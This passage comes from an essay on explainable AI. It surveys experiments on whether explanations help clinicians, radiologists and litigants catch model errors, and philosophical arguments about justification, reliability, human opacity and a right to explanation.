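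The remaining experiments suggest why this happened. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they knew there would be a model, and seeing the weights no longer put them at a disadvantage. In the fourth, half of the 800 participants saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the weights once again corrected the model less than people who didn't, by about 0.35 standard deviations, but with it the difference was not significant. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment itself. The participants were laypeople working with one simple model, so experts might behave differently.

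An intelligible model can help people find its mistakes when they study the model itself, but someone working through one case after another may still miss them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented the three-bathroom apartment for their experiments because they could see that the model valued bathrooms too highly, and they note that this would have been harder with an opaque model. Caruana's team found the asthma problem in much the same way, by studying the model before anyone used it on patients. To help users notice mistakes, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking them for their own judgement first, flagging unusual cases, and perhaps hiding the model's details until a user asks for them.

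### Clinicians with faulty advice

The US Food and Drug Administration has encouraged developers to make the logic of medical AI transparent so that clinicians can review it. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether this review protects patients from biased models. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged real cases of respiratory failure from chest X-rays and other records. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from an ordinary model, and others came from models the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the model.

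Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The predictions changed their accuracy by the following number of percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The small benefit of the heatmaps with the biased model could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, and even a gain that large would undo only about two-thirds of the damage.

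For a patient who did not have pneumonia, the heatmap conspicuously highlighted bones outside the lungs, because the model was responding to signs of age such as low bone density. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. A heatmap shows only where the model is responding, so they still had to guess what it was detecting there and recognize that this was irrelevant to the diagnosis. Heatmaps may add little even when the model is sound. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's predictions. With a heatmap as well, their accuracy was 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

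Written reasoning seems easier to check than a heatmap. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 20 cases to 101 US radiologists, most of whom had help from the language model GPT-4. Radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation. Radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications were not significantly more accurate than those without AI.

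Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's errors. Their data support this in comparison with the list of five diagnoses, but not with the plain answer. When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the first diagnosis on the list in 80.0% of cases, compared with 30.4% when they saw the reasoning and 30.6% when they saw the plain answer.

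At least part of the gain seems to come from the model's improved accuracy rather than from the explanation itself. Asking GPT-4 to reason raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%, and radiologists who saw the reasoning accepted more of its correct diagnoses. The reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness. But this advantage was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format.

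The radiologists also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was faulty (94.0%) than when it was sound (90.8%). They do not seem to have checked the steps closely, although these rates are rough because there were only 20 cases. Even if they had, they could have judged only whether the reasoning was medically sound. The addition example showed that a model can give sound reasoning that it did not use to reach its answer.

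A larger study outside radiology points in the same direction. Among more than 1,500 people, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that those who received explanations were more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, including wrong ones. Explanations do not always have this effect. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology*, laypeople interpreted radiology reports. On some tasks where both they and the AI had been wrong, they switched to the correct answer after seeing the AI's explanation for its wrong one. An explanation can evidently contain information that helps people reject the conclusion it supports. A hospital cannot assume its own explanations will do this without testing them on wrong predictions as well as right ones.

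### Court rulings and the decision to appeal

Unlike clinicians, who can overrule a model, people who lose in court can usually only accept the ruling or appeal. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, reports the results. Some participants received an explanation of how the AI worked, others of how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received none.

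All ratings were on seven-point scales. Participants' confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Their emotional confidence in it rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 with the explanation of how the AI worked, and to 4.33 with the explanation of the recommendation. These changes are substantial, but even with an explanation the average participant was more inclined to appeal than not.

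The researchers attribute much of the effect to respect, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says that explanations signal that a court takes people's concerns seriously. If so, people may trust a ruling more because of how the court treated them, regardless of what they learned about the AI.

This is a good outcome if the ruling is right. Appeals take money and time, and someone who loses fairly is better off knowing it than suspecting that a machine has treated them arbitrarily. But appeals also correct mistakes. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes this practical value of contesting a decision from its value in respecting the litigant's dignity. An explanation could make people feel more respected while making them less likely to challenge wrong rulings.

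The average intention to appeal does not reveal which of these is happening. Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases and 100 of the rulings are wrong. Without explanations, half of them appeal whether or not the ruling is right, so the appeal court hears 500 cases and corrects 50 errors. Explanations then reduce the number of appeals to 400. If they discourage everyone equally, the court corrects only 40 errors. If they help people recognise which rulings are wrong, 340 people with sound rulings and 60 with wrong ones might appeal, and the court corrects ten more errors than it did without explanations while hearing 100 fewer cases. Both kinds of explanation would look equally successful in a survey of trust and intention to appeal.

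In the Dublin study, a general account of how the AI works reduced the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as the 0.93 points for the account of the recommendation. This makes the less favourable possibility harder to dismiss, because a general account contains nothing about a litigant's own case and so cannot help them tell whether their ruling is mistaken. It can give people a good reason for confidence if the system is reliable, but a court with an unreliable system could publish much the same account and might discourage just as many appeals.

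People respond to human oversight in a similar way. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people regard AI judges as less fair than human ones, and that making the AI interpretable narrows the gap. For *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) then asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the review was minimal. It closed fully among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem legitimate. An explanation carries the same risk if it raises trust regardless of the system's quality.

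All these participants judged imagined or described cases, and people facing a real sentence or debt may react differently. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI in UK justice, found no study of the effects on people whose own cases had involved AI. A court that introduces explanations could start to study these effects by recording how many appeals it receives and how many succeed. In the invented example, 10% of appeals succeed before the court introduces explanations. That share stays at 10% if explanations discourage everyone equally from appealing, and rises to 15% if they help people recognise wrong rulings.

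## Justification and the comparison with human decision-makers

An appeal court usually decides whether a ruling was right without trying to find out what went on in the trial judge's mind. Philosophers similarly distinguish motivating reasons, which actually moved someone to act, from normative reasons. A justification gives normative reasons, which count in favour of an act whether or not they moved anybody.

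Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, illustrate the distinction with John, who fears he has caught a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because he knows the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. This explains his donation but does not justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting any patients at risk.

### The case for justification over explanation

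Babic and colleagues argue that LIME and SHAP are supposed to provide something like a motivating reason, an account of what led the model to its output, but provide only an approximation made afterwards. The approximation is not a good normative reason either, because nothing in its calculation reliably tracks moral considerations. They imagine Tom, a patient whom an opaque system has placed low in a queue for a kidney. The hospital can discuss, without knowing how the system ranked him, how badly he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how long he would benefit compared with other patients. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a reliable system whose decisions are justifiable, even if nobody can explain it.

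They add that understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. People trust paracetamol although scientists still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. And if an otherwise simple and fair formula for the kidney queue penalised anyone who drove a red sports car, patients who understood the formula would trust it less. But those patients would be right to trust it less, and they could do so only because they knew how it worked, so understanding helps people decide when to withhold trust even though it may not produce it.

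The comparison with appeal courts also has limits. Babic and colleagues say that an appeal judge reviews the reasons in the trial judge's opinion, even if she suspects the trial judge of favouring the police. They acknowledge an exception for extreme cases such as bribery, so improper grounds can matter. The trial judge also wrote and signed the opinion, whereas a scoring model returns only a number and someone else has to write the reasons.

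### A right decision on irrelevant grounds

In the loan experiment described earlier, a language model refused one applicant, citing high debts, and approved another whose application differed only in a sentence about religion. If the debts really were too high for any sensible lender, the refusal was correct, and the lender can justify it by pointing to the debts. The refused applicant can still object that the lender did not apply the same standard to everyone.

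Babic and colleagues can accommodate this objection because they allow people to assess the process as well as the outcome. They also accept that someone might want to rule out race, ethnicity or religion as a factor whatever the consequences. But such a rule concerns what influences the decision, and a list of good reasons for refusing the loan cannot show that the lender followed the rule.

A more extreme version of their kidney example raises the same difficulty. In a queue of 100 patients, 50 white patients in their fifties and in poor health all come before 50 Black patients in their twenties and in good health. Babic and colleagues find this order hard to justify by its results, but suggest that one might defend it if the hospital had drawn lots. That justification depends on a true account of how the decision was made. The hospital would need very good evidence that it had held a fair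 draw, because such a draw would put all the white patients first only about once in 10²⁹ attempts.

The researchers found the effect of religion by testing the model's behaviour, without relying on any explanation of it, so their finding is no defence of LIME or SHAP. But justification does need some facts about how a system decides, and such tests can often supply them.

An organisation might also find a justification for whatever its system returns. Babic and colleagues accept that people can give false justifications, but think that requiring a justification still checks power because it gives others a claim to examine. If a hospital says that it treated the sickest patients first in a flu outbreak, outsiders can ask whether it did, and whether it was worse at recognising sickness in Black patients. The check is stronger if the hospital announced its criterion beforehand. Otherwise it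 could switch halfway through from treating the sickest first to treating the poorest first, and end up with balanced totals despite judging patients by different rules.

Babic and colleagues want people to write these justifications because they doubt that machines can decide between competing values. A language model could write one for every decision, but if its justifications were equally persuasive for right and wrong decisions, they would be no evidence that a decision was right.

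### Reliability in place of understanding

Even a sound justification for one decision does not show that an opaque system will get the next one right. The reliability view addresses this by treating the system's record as the grounds for relying on it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People may rely on a method if they have good evidence that it usually gives correct results.
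2. Tests can provide this evidence by comparing the method's results with the facts, even if nobody knows how the method works.
3. Some opaque systems have passed such tests for a particular task.
4. People may therefore rely on those systems for that task.

The history of medicine supports the second premise. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and they still do not know exactly how lithium stabilises mood. A plausible but untested theory can even do harm. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, a disfiguring operation, because they believed removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that less drastic surgery worked as well.

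Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, developed a version of this view called computational reliabilism, originally for computer simulations whose steps nobody can check. On this view, someone is justified in believing a result if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of this reliability comes from checking the program against its specification and against measurements, from showing that results survive small changes in the assumptions, from the record of similar methods, and from expert judgement. Durán has since extended the view to other algorithms and describes it as externalist, because the justification comes from outside the algorithm's inner workings. Gathering the evidence takes work, but *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* points out that people who act on a system's results cannot simply assume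 the results are correct, since an error may have serious moral and legal consequences.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan reaches a compatible conclusion from a different starting point. According to Pedeferri's (2021) summary in *Against Interpretability*, she argues that people mostly want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as fairness, and should be open to other ways of achieving them. She also doubts that tracing a network's calculation would reveal its justification, since this would be like asking people why they gave an answer and hearing how their neurons had fired.

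This comparison fits the fictional bank that showed Lucie 150,000 weighted connections, but not a points table, where the steps are themselves considerations such as late payments and time in a job. An applicant who follows those steps learns both what produced the score and what the lender thinks supports it. Krishnan's point is therefore more a reason to doubt the value of tracing opaque networks than to be indifferent between them and readable models.

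Some defenders of reliability go further and argue that choosing a readable but less accurate system in medicine is a "lethal prejudice", because patients will die from the extra errors. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate opaque ones, which gives designers a reason to build them. An accurate system helps no one if doctors refuse to use it. The "lethal prejudice" argument also assumes that readable systems are less accurate, but the difference was very small in the heart attack survey and the pneumonia study.

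The comparison with drugs is weakest at the third premise. A drug trial gives the drug to some patients at random and measures whether they do better than the rest. The usual test of a model measures only whether it predicts the outcomes in old records. The pneumonia networks could pass that test and still be dangerous to use in deciding which patients to send home, because of what they had presumably learned about asthma.

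A defender of the reliability view can accept this. The networks had passed a test of predicting deaths under normal care, but nobody had tested them for deciding whom to send home. On this view, hospitals should use each system only for the task on which it has been shown to be reliable, as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. This is a good answer, but it requires far more evidence than a high score on old data, and few of the systems discussed so far have been through a trial for their intended task.

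### Where a good record falls short

A model's accuracy across a group does not show how reliable its decision about a particular person is. Suppose a model is right about 9,500 of 10,000 patients, but about only 100 of the 200 who have a rare condition. A doctor who knows only the overall figure will be 95% confident about every patient, including those with the rare condition, for whom the model is right only half the time.

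Testing each group separately would reveal this, but only if someone thought of the group in advance. A doctor with a readable model could see that it didn't take the condition into account. The average also doesn't show how serious each error is. The philosopher Paul Humphreys has argued that a few very serious mistakes can undermine a method's claim to be reliable even if they barely affect its error rate. A system that identifies suspects from photographs might be almost always right and still lead to an innocent person's imprisonment. Eyewitnesses create the same danger, so this is an argument for additional safeguards when errors are grave, whether people or machines make them.

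A system can also accurately predict the wrong thing. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. It predicted the cost of each patient's treatment as a proxy for how ill the patient was. Because health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores. The researchers calculated that correcting this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. More accurate predictions of cost would not have corrected it. Courts face a similar problem because a tool such as COMPAS can be tested against later arrests but not directly against later crimes, many of which never lead to an arrest.

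A record may also stop applying when conditions change. Oh and Jin describe a 2021 study by Alex DeGrave and colleagues of networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on test images from the same sources as their training images. But the images of infected and healthy patients had come from different places, and the networks had learned to use signs of the source, such as the markers that label a patient's left or right side. When the researchers swapped these markers between images, the output changed far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. Such failures support Grote's argument in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity is a problem in medicine partly because it can prevent people from ensuring that a model will work elsewhere.

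Explanations helped in this case because heatmaps highlighted the markers. But as Oh and Jin point out, the heatmaps highlighted cloudy patches in the lungs in the same way. Only someone who knew about X-rays could tell which was a sign of disease.

Oh and Jin then consider a feature that testing on the available data would never expose. Suppose sick patients lie differently on the table from healthy ones in every hospital the researchers can reach. A model that relies on posture and a model that relies on the lungs will then make the same predictions on all the available data, so their records will be identical. Adding hospitals with the same pattern will not help. A sick patient who lay as healthy patients do could separate the models, but researchers would not find one by collecting more of the same data. They would have to look for a ward that positions everyone alike or deliberately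 alter an image, and both require some knowledge of the disease.

The problem remains even if a model is correct about everyone. A scientist with such a model and a faithful explanation of it could form a true belief about the disease only by luck, because another equally well-supported model would have led to a false belief.

Oh and Jin do not dispute that a good record can justify believing a prediction, but they argue that it does not by itself justify claims about causes. A bank with a well-tested model may have good grounds to expect that an applicant will default. Those grounds do not show that the applicant's short time in a job would cause the default, or that staying longer would make repayment more likely. A doctor needs this kind of causal knowledge to decide what to treat, although a lender that needs only a prediction can do without it.

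### Whether people are any less opaque

Another argument for tolerating opacity, which does not depend on a system's accuracy, is that critics apply a double standard. Zerilli and three colleagues make this argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). Nobody can trace how a judge's brain arrives at a sentence or a loan officer's at a refusal. We still accept the reasons these officials give, although psychologists have found that such reasons are often inaccurate. If that is enough from a person, it seems unfair to demand a complete and accurate account of a machine's processing.

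The best-known evidence comes from a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. They described an experiment in which shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of the shoppers gave position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it, nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

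In another experiment in the paper, closer to an official decision, participants read a job applicant's file and rated her on several qualities. The researchers varied details such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during an interview. Participants' reports of what had influenced them bore little relation to the real effects, except when they rated her intelligence. The reports closely matched the guesses of people who had not read the file and were describing how such details would affect them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer the causes of their judgements from common ideas about what influences people, rather than observing those causes. On this account, a person's explanation resembles the output of a separate explanation tool.

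Studies of "choice blindness" show how readily people explain decisions they never made. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. They noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they gave reasons for the choice, and some praised features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

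*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* cites research by Merim Bilalić and colleagues as evidence that even experts often decide well and rationalise afterwards. In one of those studies, chess players who had found a familiar solution said they were looking for a better one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the first.

These experiments show that sincere people can be wrong about their own reasons, but not how often this happens when a judge or doctor decides something important. The stockings were identical, so any reason a shopper gave for choosing one pair was bound to be wrong. Participants in the job experiment did know what had affected their ratings of intelligence, perhaps because people have clear rules about what counts as a sign of it. Lending and sentencing also have explicit rules. Even if people are often wrong about their reasons, their decisions could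 still sometimes be more transparent than those of an opaque model.

Societies also have safeguards against human opacity. They require judges to publish reasons and to withdraw from cases in which they have an interest, and they let losing parties appeal. Grant reviewers have to write down their reasons. These safeguards exist partly because people do not trust official reasoning they cannot see. Treating machines and people alike could therefore mean imposing more safeguards on machines.

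### Stated reasons as commitments

One reply to the charge of a double standard is that giving a reason can change how a person decides later. Suppose a recruiter rejects a candidate and cites lack of experience. Even if the real cause was something else, colleagues will object if the recruiter then hires someone with no more experience. To avoid this, the recruiter will tend to apply the stated reason in later decisions, and it may become a real influence on them. Philosophers call this effect mindshaping, because people who describe their own minds in this way also shape them.

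The choice-blindness research gives this idea some support. In a follow-up study, people who saw the same pairs of faces again tended to choose the face the experimenter had handed them, not the one they had originally preferred. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues gave people false feedback about their answers to political questions, and many defended views they had not expressed. Their shift toward those views was still measurable a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for them. Such explanations were false when people gave them but became better guides to what they would do next.

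LIME and SHAP have no such effect, because producing an explanation does not change the model. If LIME attributes a prisoner's high risk score to age when the model actually used ethnicity, the model will still use ethnicity for the next prisoner. A language model's stated reason for a loan decision does not affect its decision on the next applicant either, unless the lender includes that reason in the new prompt or trains the model on it. People who are used to reasons given by humans may wrongly assume that these explanations commit the model to deciding later cases on the same grounds.

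This difference matters, but it helps future applicants more than the one who has already received a false account. It also depends on someone noticing inconsistency. Complaints of inconsistency may be rare because people generally act on their stated reasons, or only because nobody can compare enough decisions to tell when they don't. Detecting a single recruiter's bias might take hundreds of cases. An organisation can also make commitments on its model's behalf. A bank that tells an applicant that debt was the reason could promise to treat everyone with the same debt alike, and then check whether its model does so. The commitment would be the bank's own, and it would be only as reliable as those checks.

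Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard more directly. In *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022), they argue that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people, and they discuss automated transport in this context. When a self-driving car misreads a road sign, engineers need to know what went wrong inside the system, because every other car with the same software may make the same mistake. A human driver usually only has to say that she did not see the sign, because her error does not spread to other drivers, who have a fair idea of what causes it.

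Similarly, in lending, a fault in a model affects everyone the bank assesses, whereas a loan officer's odd habit affects only that officer's customers. People can also reasonably ask more of a bank's model than of a judge. A judge's brain cannot be replaced with a more readable one, but a bank can often replace an opaque model with a points table or an additive model and lose little accuracy. Where that option exists, using an opaque model is a choice that the bank needs to justify.

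### Explanations that do not trace the mechanism

Zerilli has since argued for human-style explanations on grounds that are not limited to fairness to machines. He starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. It is far easier to predict a chess computer's next move by treating it as a player that knows the rules and wants to win than by following its circuits. Attributing beliefs and goals to the computer is useful whether or not anything inside it corresponds to them.

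Zerilli argues that a brief explanation of this sort is often enough for judging a decision if it lets people predict what the system will do in other cases. Suppose a council bans tall buildings. A developer who wants to know whether the ban is reasonable would be helped by hearing that the council believed it would protect nearby parks, while scans of the councillors' brains during the vote would be useless. Prediction tests the explanation, because if the stated considerations really led to the decision, they should lead to the same result again. Zerilli asks that explanations of a model predict its decisions at least as well as human reasons predict human decisions, but concedes that it may be impossible to measure how well human reasons do this.

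Zerilli's clearest example is the image classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies. LIME revealed roughly this reasoning: snow indicates a wolf, this picture contains snow, so it shows a wolf. Anyone who knows that snow is not a feature of wolves can reject the classification without inspecting the network's weights. Zerilli accepts that people need a deeper explanation when the short one predicts poorly, when engineers have to repair a fault, or when a correlation makes no sense to anyone.

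This works well when the explanation names the feature that the model used. But Zerilli also allows for explanations that do not. He considers a case like the one Rudin raised about COMPAS, in which an explanation cites race although the model uses only age and criminal history. He writes that such an explanation would be partly misleading but still valuable if it predicted the scores accurately. That may be true for a researcher who studies inequality. But a prisoner who challenged the score on this basis would be objecting to a factor that the model did not use, and the authorities could refute the challenge by showing that race was not among the inputs.

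The test of prediction fails here because it covers people as they are, while someone who receives an explanation often wants to change something. Suppose a lender's model relies on postcode, but the explanation given is income, which predicts the decisions nearly as well because richer people live in certain places. An applicant who gets a better job without moving house breaks the usual link between income and postcode, much like the sick patient who lies on the table as a healthy one would. The explanation predicts that the applicant will now be approved, but the model rejects them again because their postcode hasn't changed.

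Esposito (2023), in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, separates explanation from mechanism even more completely. She draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that communication never transfers thoughts between people. Each person constructs their own understanding from what the other says, and neither needs access to the other's mind. On this view, an explanation is a further message that answers a request for clarification, and it succeeds if the recipient understands enough to respond, object or take the matter further. Esposito argues that explanations of AI can work in the same way, and that they will usually contain different information from what the machine used. Developers would not have to make a system simpler or less accurate to explain it, because the explanation comes afterwards and can vary with the person who asks.

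Esposito's account describes well what people do when they explain themselves, and it accounts for why different applicants need different explanations. She also wants explanations to give people some control over machines, including the ability to contest their results, though she concedes that a successful explanation does not guarantee that people will use the results properly. But control also requires the explanation to be true of the decision in the respects that the person wants to contest, and her standard for success omits this requirement. If the lender in the postcode example writes to a refused applicant about income, the applicant can understand the letter perfectly and reply with payslips, but the postcode may never come up.

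## The moral claim to an explanation

The lender that cited income in its letter, when its model had relied on postcode, gave the applicant false information. Whether it also wronged the applicant depends on what it owed them. Most codes of AI ethics assume that organisations owe people some kind of explanation. Philosophers have tried to work out why, and their answers matter in practice because the kind of explanation an organisation should give depends on why it owes one.

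### Explicability in the codes of ethics

The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls compared AI guidelines in 2019 and found the four principles familiar from medical ethics: do good, avoid harm, respect autonomy and act justly. They added a fifth, explicability, which combines the answers to two questions. *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (Cheon, 2025) gives these as "How does it work?" and "Who is responsible for the way it works?" The first question concerns intelligibility and the second accountability. An organisation can provide one without the other, as when a bank manager takes full responsibility for a model that nobody at the bank understands.

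In a 2018 report, the House of Lords committee on AI made intelligibility its aim and treated technical transparency and explainability as two ways to achieve it. It thought explainability would usually be more useful to citizens and consumers. In the terms used here, however, explainability may never lead to intelligibility, because an explainable system can remain opaque.

The European Commission's expert group (2019) made explicability one of its four principles. It asked for transparent processes, openness about what a system is for and can do, and decisions that are explainable, as far as possible, to the people they affect. Where a black box made explanation impossible, it accepted other measures, such as traceability and audits. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation defines explainability as making a system's outcomes intelligible, including understanding how each part of the algorithm contributes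 to them. The World Health Organization (2021) wants AI for health to be intelligible to developers, clinicians, patients and regulators, and explainable to each according to their capacity to understand.

The lender with the opaque model could probably satisfy the European wording by keeping good records and submitting to audits. It would struggle to satisfy UNESCO's, because nobody can say what each part of its model contributes. The codes therefore share a value but differ on what an organisation must do to respect it. Cheon adds that Floridi and his colleagues never made clear how strong the duty is.

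### Which decisions need explaining

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that AI ethics codes are wrong to require explanations of decision-making processes, as Floridi and his colleagues did when they asked for "a factual, direct, and clear explanation of the decision-making process". He thinks that only results that could harm someone need explaining. If his daughter hits her brother, he wants to know why, but if she suddenly starts dancing, "I don't know" is a good enough answer, and nobody would demand that children in general be explicable. Similarly, the human opponents of the Go program AlphaGo had no claim to an explanation of its moves.

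Another of Robbins's examples is less convincing. An algorithm that analyses emergency calls recognised cardiac arrest with 93% accuracy, against 73% for human operators, and did so 30 seconds sooner on average. Robbins says it cannot cause harm, because a patient whose cardiac arrest it misses is no worse off than without it. But an operator who relies on the algorithm may be falsely reassured when it gives no alert, much as the hospital clinicians described earlier followed biased predictions. The algorithm's accuracy is a better reason to use it without an explanation.

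Robbins's distinction limits which decisions need explaining, but it leaves the content of an explanation much as it was. He wants the explanation of a result to list the considerations that led to it. He imagines a chess player who makes the best available move because it leaves the board looking balanced. The move is justified, but nobody should take this player's advice about the next one. The explanation must therefore accurately describe the process that produced the result.

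The "catch" in Robbins's title is a dilemma for anyone who wants explainable machine learning. People can use an explanation to check a decision only if they already know which considerations are acceptable. If they do know, he argues, they can write those considerations into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning. He concludes that nobody should use machine learning for decisions that require an explanation.

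This objection overlooks the difference between knowing what should count and knowing how much it should count. Doctors knew that age mattered in pneumonia, but they could not have drawn the additive model's age curve themselves. They could still see that the model's asthma term was dangerous. The objection does not apply to models like this one, because people can check them after training. It is stronger against opaque models, whose considerations nobody can check directly.

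Cheon accepts that explicability matters only in morally significant cases. In those cases, Cheon defends it as a prima facie duty, which binds unless a weightier duty overrides it, as the principles of medical ethics do. Accuracy may override explicability in diagnosis, and speed may override it in an emergency. Privacy may also override it, for instance if fully explaining a hiring decision would reveal personal information about an applicant. Developers share the duty with regulators and the organisations that commission their systems.

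Robbins and Cheon also disagree about who should receive the explanation. Robbins holds that its purpose is to keep a human in control, so it should go to the person using the system. A borrower who is told they were refused because their debts were too high for their income cannot judge whether that ratio justified the refusal. Cheon replies that an explanation may be necessary for such a judgement even if it is not sufficient. The loan officer needs one to make an informed decision, and the borrower needs one to know whether to trust it.

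Cheon holds that trust involves more than expecting something to work. According to the philosopher Karen Jones, trustworthy people are competent and also treat the fact that someone is counting on them as a reason to act. A model cannot do the latter, so Cheon applies the idea to the whole arrangement of developers, users and institutions around it. Cheon then argues that if the algorithm is opaque, nobody can tell what its decisions are based on or whether they are fair. That goes too far, since explanations are one of several sources of evidence, and tests such as the paired loan applications can also reveal unfair treatment.

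### Vredenburgh on informed self-advocacy

A duty that other considerations can override gives a refused borrower little to insist on. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues for something firmer. In 2009 Washington, D.C. set out to improve its schools and introduced a proprietary model to score its teachers. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody able to tell them why. She compares their position to that of Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns what crime he is supposed to have committed. Her argument runs as follows:

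1. People have a right to a protection if they need it to secure a weighty and widespread interest against a threat, and if it does not cost others too much.
2. People have such an interest in informed self-advocacy, which means having a say in the rules, being able to adjust their behaviour to them, and getting mistakes corrected.
3. Opacity threatens this interest in institutions that have power over people and that people cannot reasonably avoid.
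4. Explanations protect the interest better than the alternatives.
5. Institutions can provide them at a tolerable cost.

People therefore have a right to explanations from such institutions. These include private firms that control important goods, because opting out is too burdensome to be a real choice.

A critic might say that people need only evidence of wrongdoing, which is easier to provide than an explanation. Vredenburgh considers the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer used a personality test and rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and although nobody had given him an explanation, he had enough evidence for his father to file a discrimination complaint.

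Behm's father was a retired lawyer, but Vredenburgh points out that most people in Behm's position would not have known they had grounds for complaint. Someone who learns that an employer rejected them over a credit score probably doesn't know that the employer was using it to measure trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful measure. They need to know why the employer thinks the score is relevant, and attribution methods such as SHAP do not provide that reason. Selbst and Barocas similarly argue that technical work on explanation may satisfy existing law without helping anyone assess whether the basis of a decision is defensible.

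Vredenburgh therefore asks for two kinds of explanation. To influence rules and correct mistakes, people need to know the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan ahead, they need to know the rule and what generally causes the outcome it rewards, such as repaying a loan. These causes are facts about borrowers, not the model, so knowing them is useful only if the stated rule accurately describes the model.

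The objection that worries Vredenburgh most is about cost. Explanations simple enough for non-experts may be too inaccurate to use, and writing a personal explanation for everyone would be too expensive. She answers that institutions should describe their rules at a high level and give people free access to experts, as welfare offices once did by assigning caseworkers.

Her example is an Australian system for detecting benefit overpayments, which assumed that people earned their annual income evenly across the year. Suppose a seasonal worker earns A$26,000 between January and June, then claims benefits for the rest of the year. The system averages her income to A$1,000 a fortnight over the whole year, so it treats her as having earned money while she claimed. Once campaigners had publicised this method, people could contest overpayment notices without knowing how the system had processed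 their own files.

That worked because the rule was simple and its description exact. For complex models, Vredenburgh initially suggests explaining decisions with a simpler model that imitates the original, the kind of explanation Rudin distrusts. She accepts that some systems may allow only abstract and somewhat inaccurate descriptions, and for these her standard depends on the stakes. If an institution imposes serious harms or distributes goods to which people are entitled, it may not use an opaque procedure that leaves them unable to learn how to follow the rules. If it distributes benefits, a more abstract explanation may do, provided that it leaves everyone equally well placed to compete. Credit falls under the stricter rule if it is considered an entitlement, while a single employer's decision about a job application falls under the looser one.

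Critics have raised a further difficulty for decisions whose criteria people have to discover while deciding. A committee looking for the most original researcher, for example, cannot specify in advance what originality will look like. An explanation that helps candidates advocate for themselves must be true and checkable, and in such cases requiring one can make the choice less accurate, whether a person or a machine decides. This limits the right to an explanation but does not affect its central cases, since a lender or a welfare office can usually state its criteria beforehand.

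### Lazar on legitimate power

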